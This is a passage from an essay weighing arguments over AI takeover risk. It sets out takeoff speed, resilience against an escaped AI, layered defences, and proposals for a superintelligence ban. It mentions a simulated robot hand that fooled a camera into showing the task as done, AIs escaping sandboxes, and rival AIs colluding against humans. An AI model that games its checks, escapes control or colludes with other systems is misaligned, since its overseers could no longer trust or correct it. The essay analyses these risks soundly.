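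The new essay sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the industry's strongest critics share this worldview and so concentrate on slowing AI down. The description fits Yudkowsky and Soares fairly well. They would answer that obstacles such as clinical trials slow down people who need approval to sell a drug, but an escaped AI doesn't need approval.

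### Defences outside the box

Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience the most neglected component. A resilient society can withstand an attack and recover, so its safety doesn't depend on one company's sandbox. If a hospital can run without its network and a laboratory checks who is ordering dangerous DNA, an AI that escapes still faces major obstacles to causing harm. These defences also work against human criminals, who may use AI models that anyone can download.

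*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) sets out an agenda for making American critical infrastructure more resilient, and warns that organisations are adopting AI there faster than they are learning to guard against the risks.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes a similar criticism of RAND's plan for protecting infrastructure from a superintelligence. The plan requires people to evaluate security repeatedly, which may take years, so it seems to assume that AI will improve slowly. RAND also suggests that many existing safeguards might keep out even an arbitrarily intelligent agent. The essay replies that people of ordinary intelligence have already broken many of them.

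### One AI ahead of the rest

The more suddenly a dangerous AI appears, the less time the defenders have. Garfinkel's main criticism of the classic arguments in Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays was that they usually assumed a "brain in a box" scenario. In this scenario, AI has only modest effects on the world for years. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that can do about everything a human can, and it soon becomes far more intelligent.

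Garfinkel thought a gradual path was at least as plausible, with AI mastering more tasks each year and individual systems becoming more general. The first AI able to do everything a person can do would then arrive in a world already full of very capable systems. He also mentioned Eric Drexler's suggestion that specialised systems might perform most tasks, so that very general ones never became especially important.

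Gradual progress would let people see trends and prepare institutions in advance. They would see small failures before large ones and learn from them which safety methods worked. They could also use existing AI systems to check new ones.

Howie Lempel, who interviewed Garfinkel, objected that a really intelligent AI would give no warning. Garfinkel replied that less competent deception should show up first. He recalled a simulated robot hand that had learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it looked as if it was doing its task.

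Six years later, Garfinkel looks right about much of this. AI has advanced through many releases by several competing companies, and serious but survivable failures have come first. Drexler's alternative has done less well, because general-purpose models now do a wide range of work. But seeing a small failure has been less useful than Garfinkel hoped, as OpenAI's weeks of delay showed. He had allowed for something like this, giving climate change as an example of a problem people can see coming and still handle badly.

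None of this rules out a sudden jump later, particularly if AI takes over AI research. Garfinkel still supported more work on AI safety, but he thought the published arguments were too weak to justify how much money and how many careers people were staking on them.

Some defenders of the book's position grant that progress may be gradual but argue that this doesn't save anyone. In their example, two dozen things change between the period when people can survive a failure and the period when they can't. Twelve of the changes show up early, clever researchers imagine and test for another six, and nobody foresees the last six. If a third of the researchers' solutions fail under those last six changes, everyone dies.

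The numbers are only an illustration, but the last step assumes that every solution has to work. Suppose there are five solutions, each with an independent two-in-three chance of working. If each covers a different danger, people need all five, and their chance of survival is about 13%. If the five are overlapping barriers and any one is enough, the chance is 99.6%, though the real odds would be lower because the barriers wouldn't be fully independent. Kapoor and colleagues' portfolio is an attempt to get closer to the second case.

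Other AI systems might provide some of the overlap. Yudkowsky and Soares find it wildly implausible that several superintelligences would police one another for our benefit. They argue that people would have only one try at setting up the arrangement, and that nobody knows how to make any of the AIs care about us. The second point is stronger, because rival AIs that didn't care about humans might make a deal with one another.

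### A halt, or better defences

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide stop to large-scale development of general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They are not hopeful about an international coalition building a superintelligence carefully, because they doubt its regulators could tell when they still had to refuse permission.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and controllably. Hinton, fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative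 Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce uncertainty and build resilience while development continues. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. A ban could slow medicine and science, and push some research underground. If the book is right, those harms would be tiny compared with what the ban would prevent. The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely one thinks that is, and someone who put the chance at 10% might still want a halt.

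A halt would require governments to enforce a rule on companies, laboratories and one another, rather than contain a superintelligence. In most ways this is easier, because the people breaking the rule would be no cleverer than the people enforcing it, and training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.

But governments would need to decide where to draw the line before anyone crossed it. Nobody can measure an AI's intelligence until it exists, so a workable rule would probably have to limit something inspectors can count, such as chips. As researchers found ways to do more with fewer chips, the limit would have to come down. The rule would also have to hold in every country capable of building a superintelligence, including those that thought their rivals were cheating.

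If the book's fourth premise is right, one serious violation of a ban could lead to the extinction the book predicts. A ban with a 2% chance of failing each year would have about an even chance of lasting 34 years. That might be long enough to solve alignment, if people used the time to work on it.
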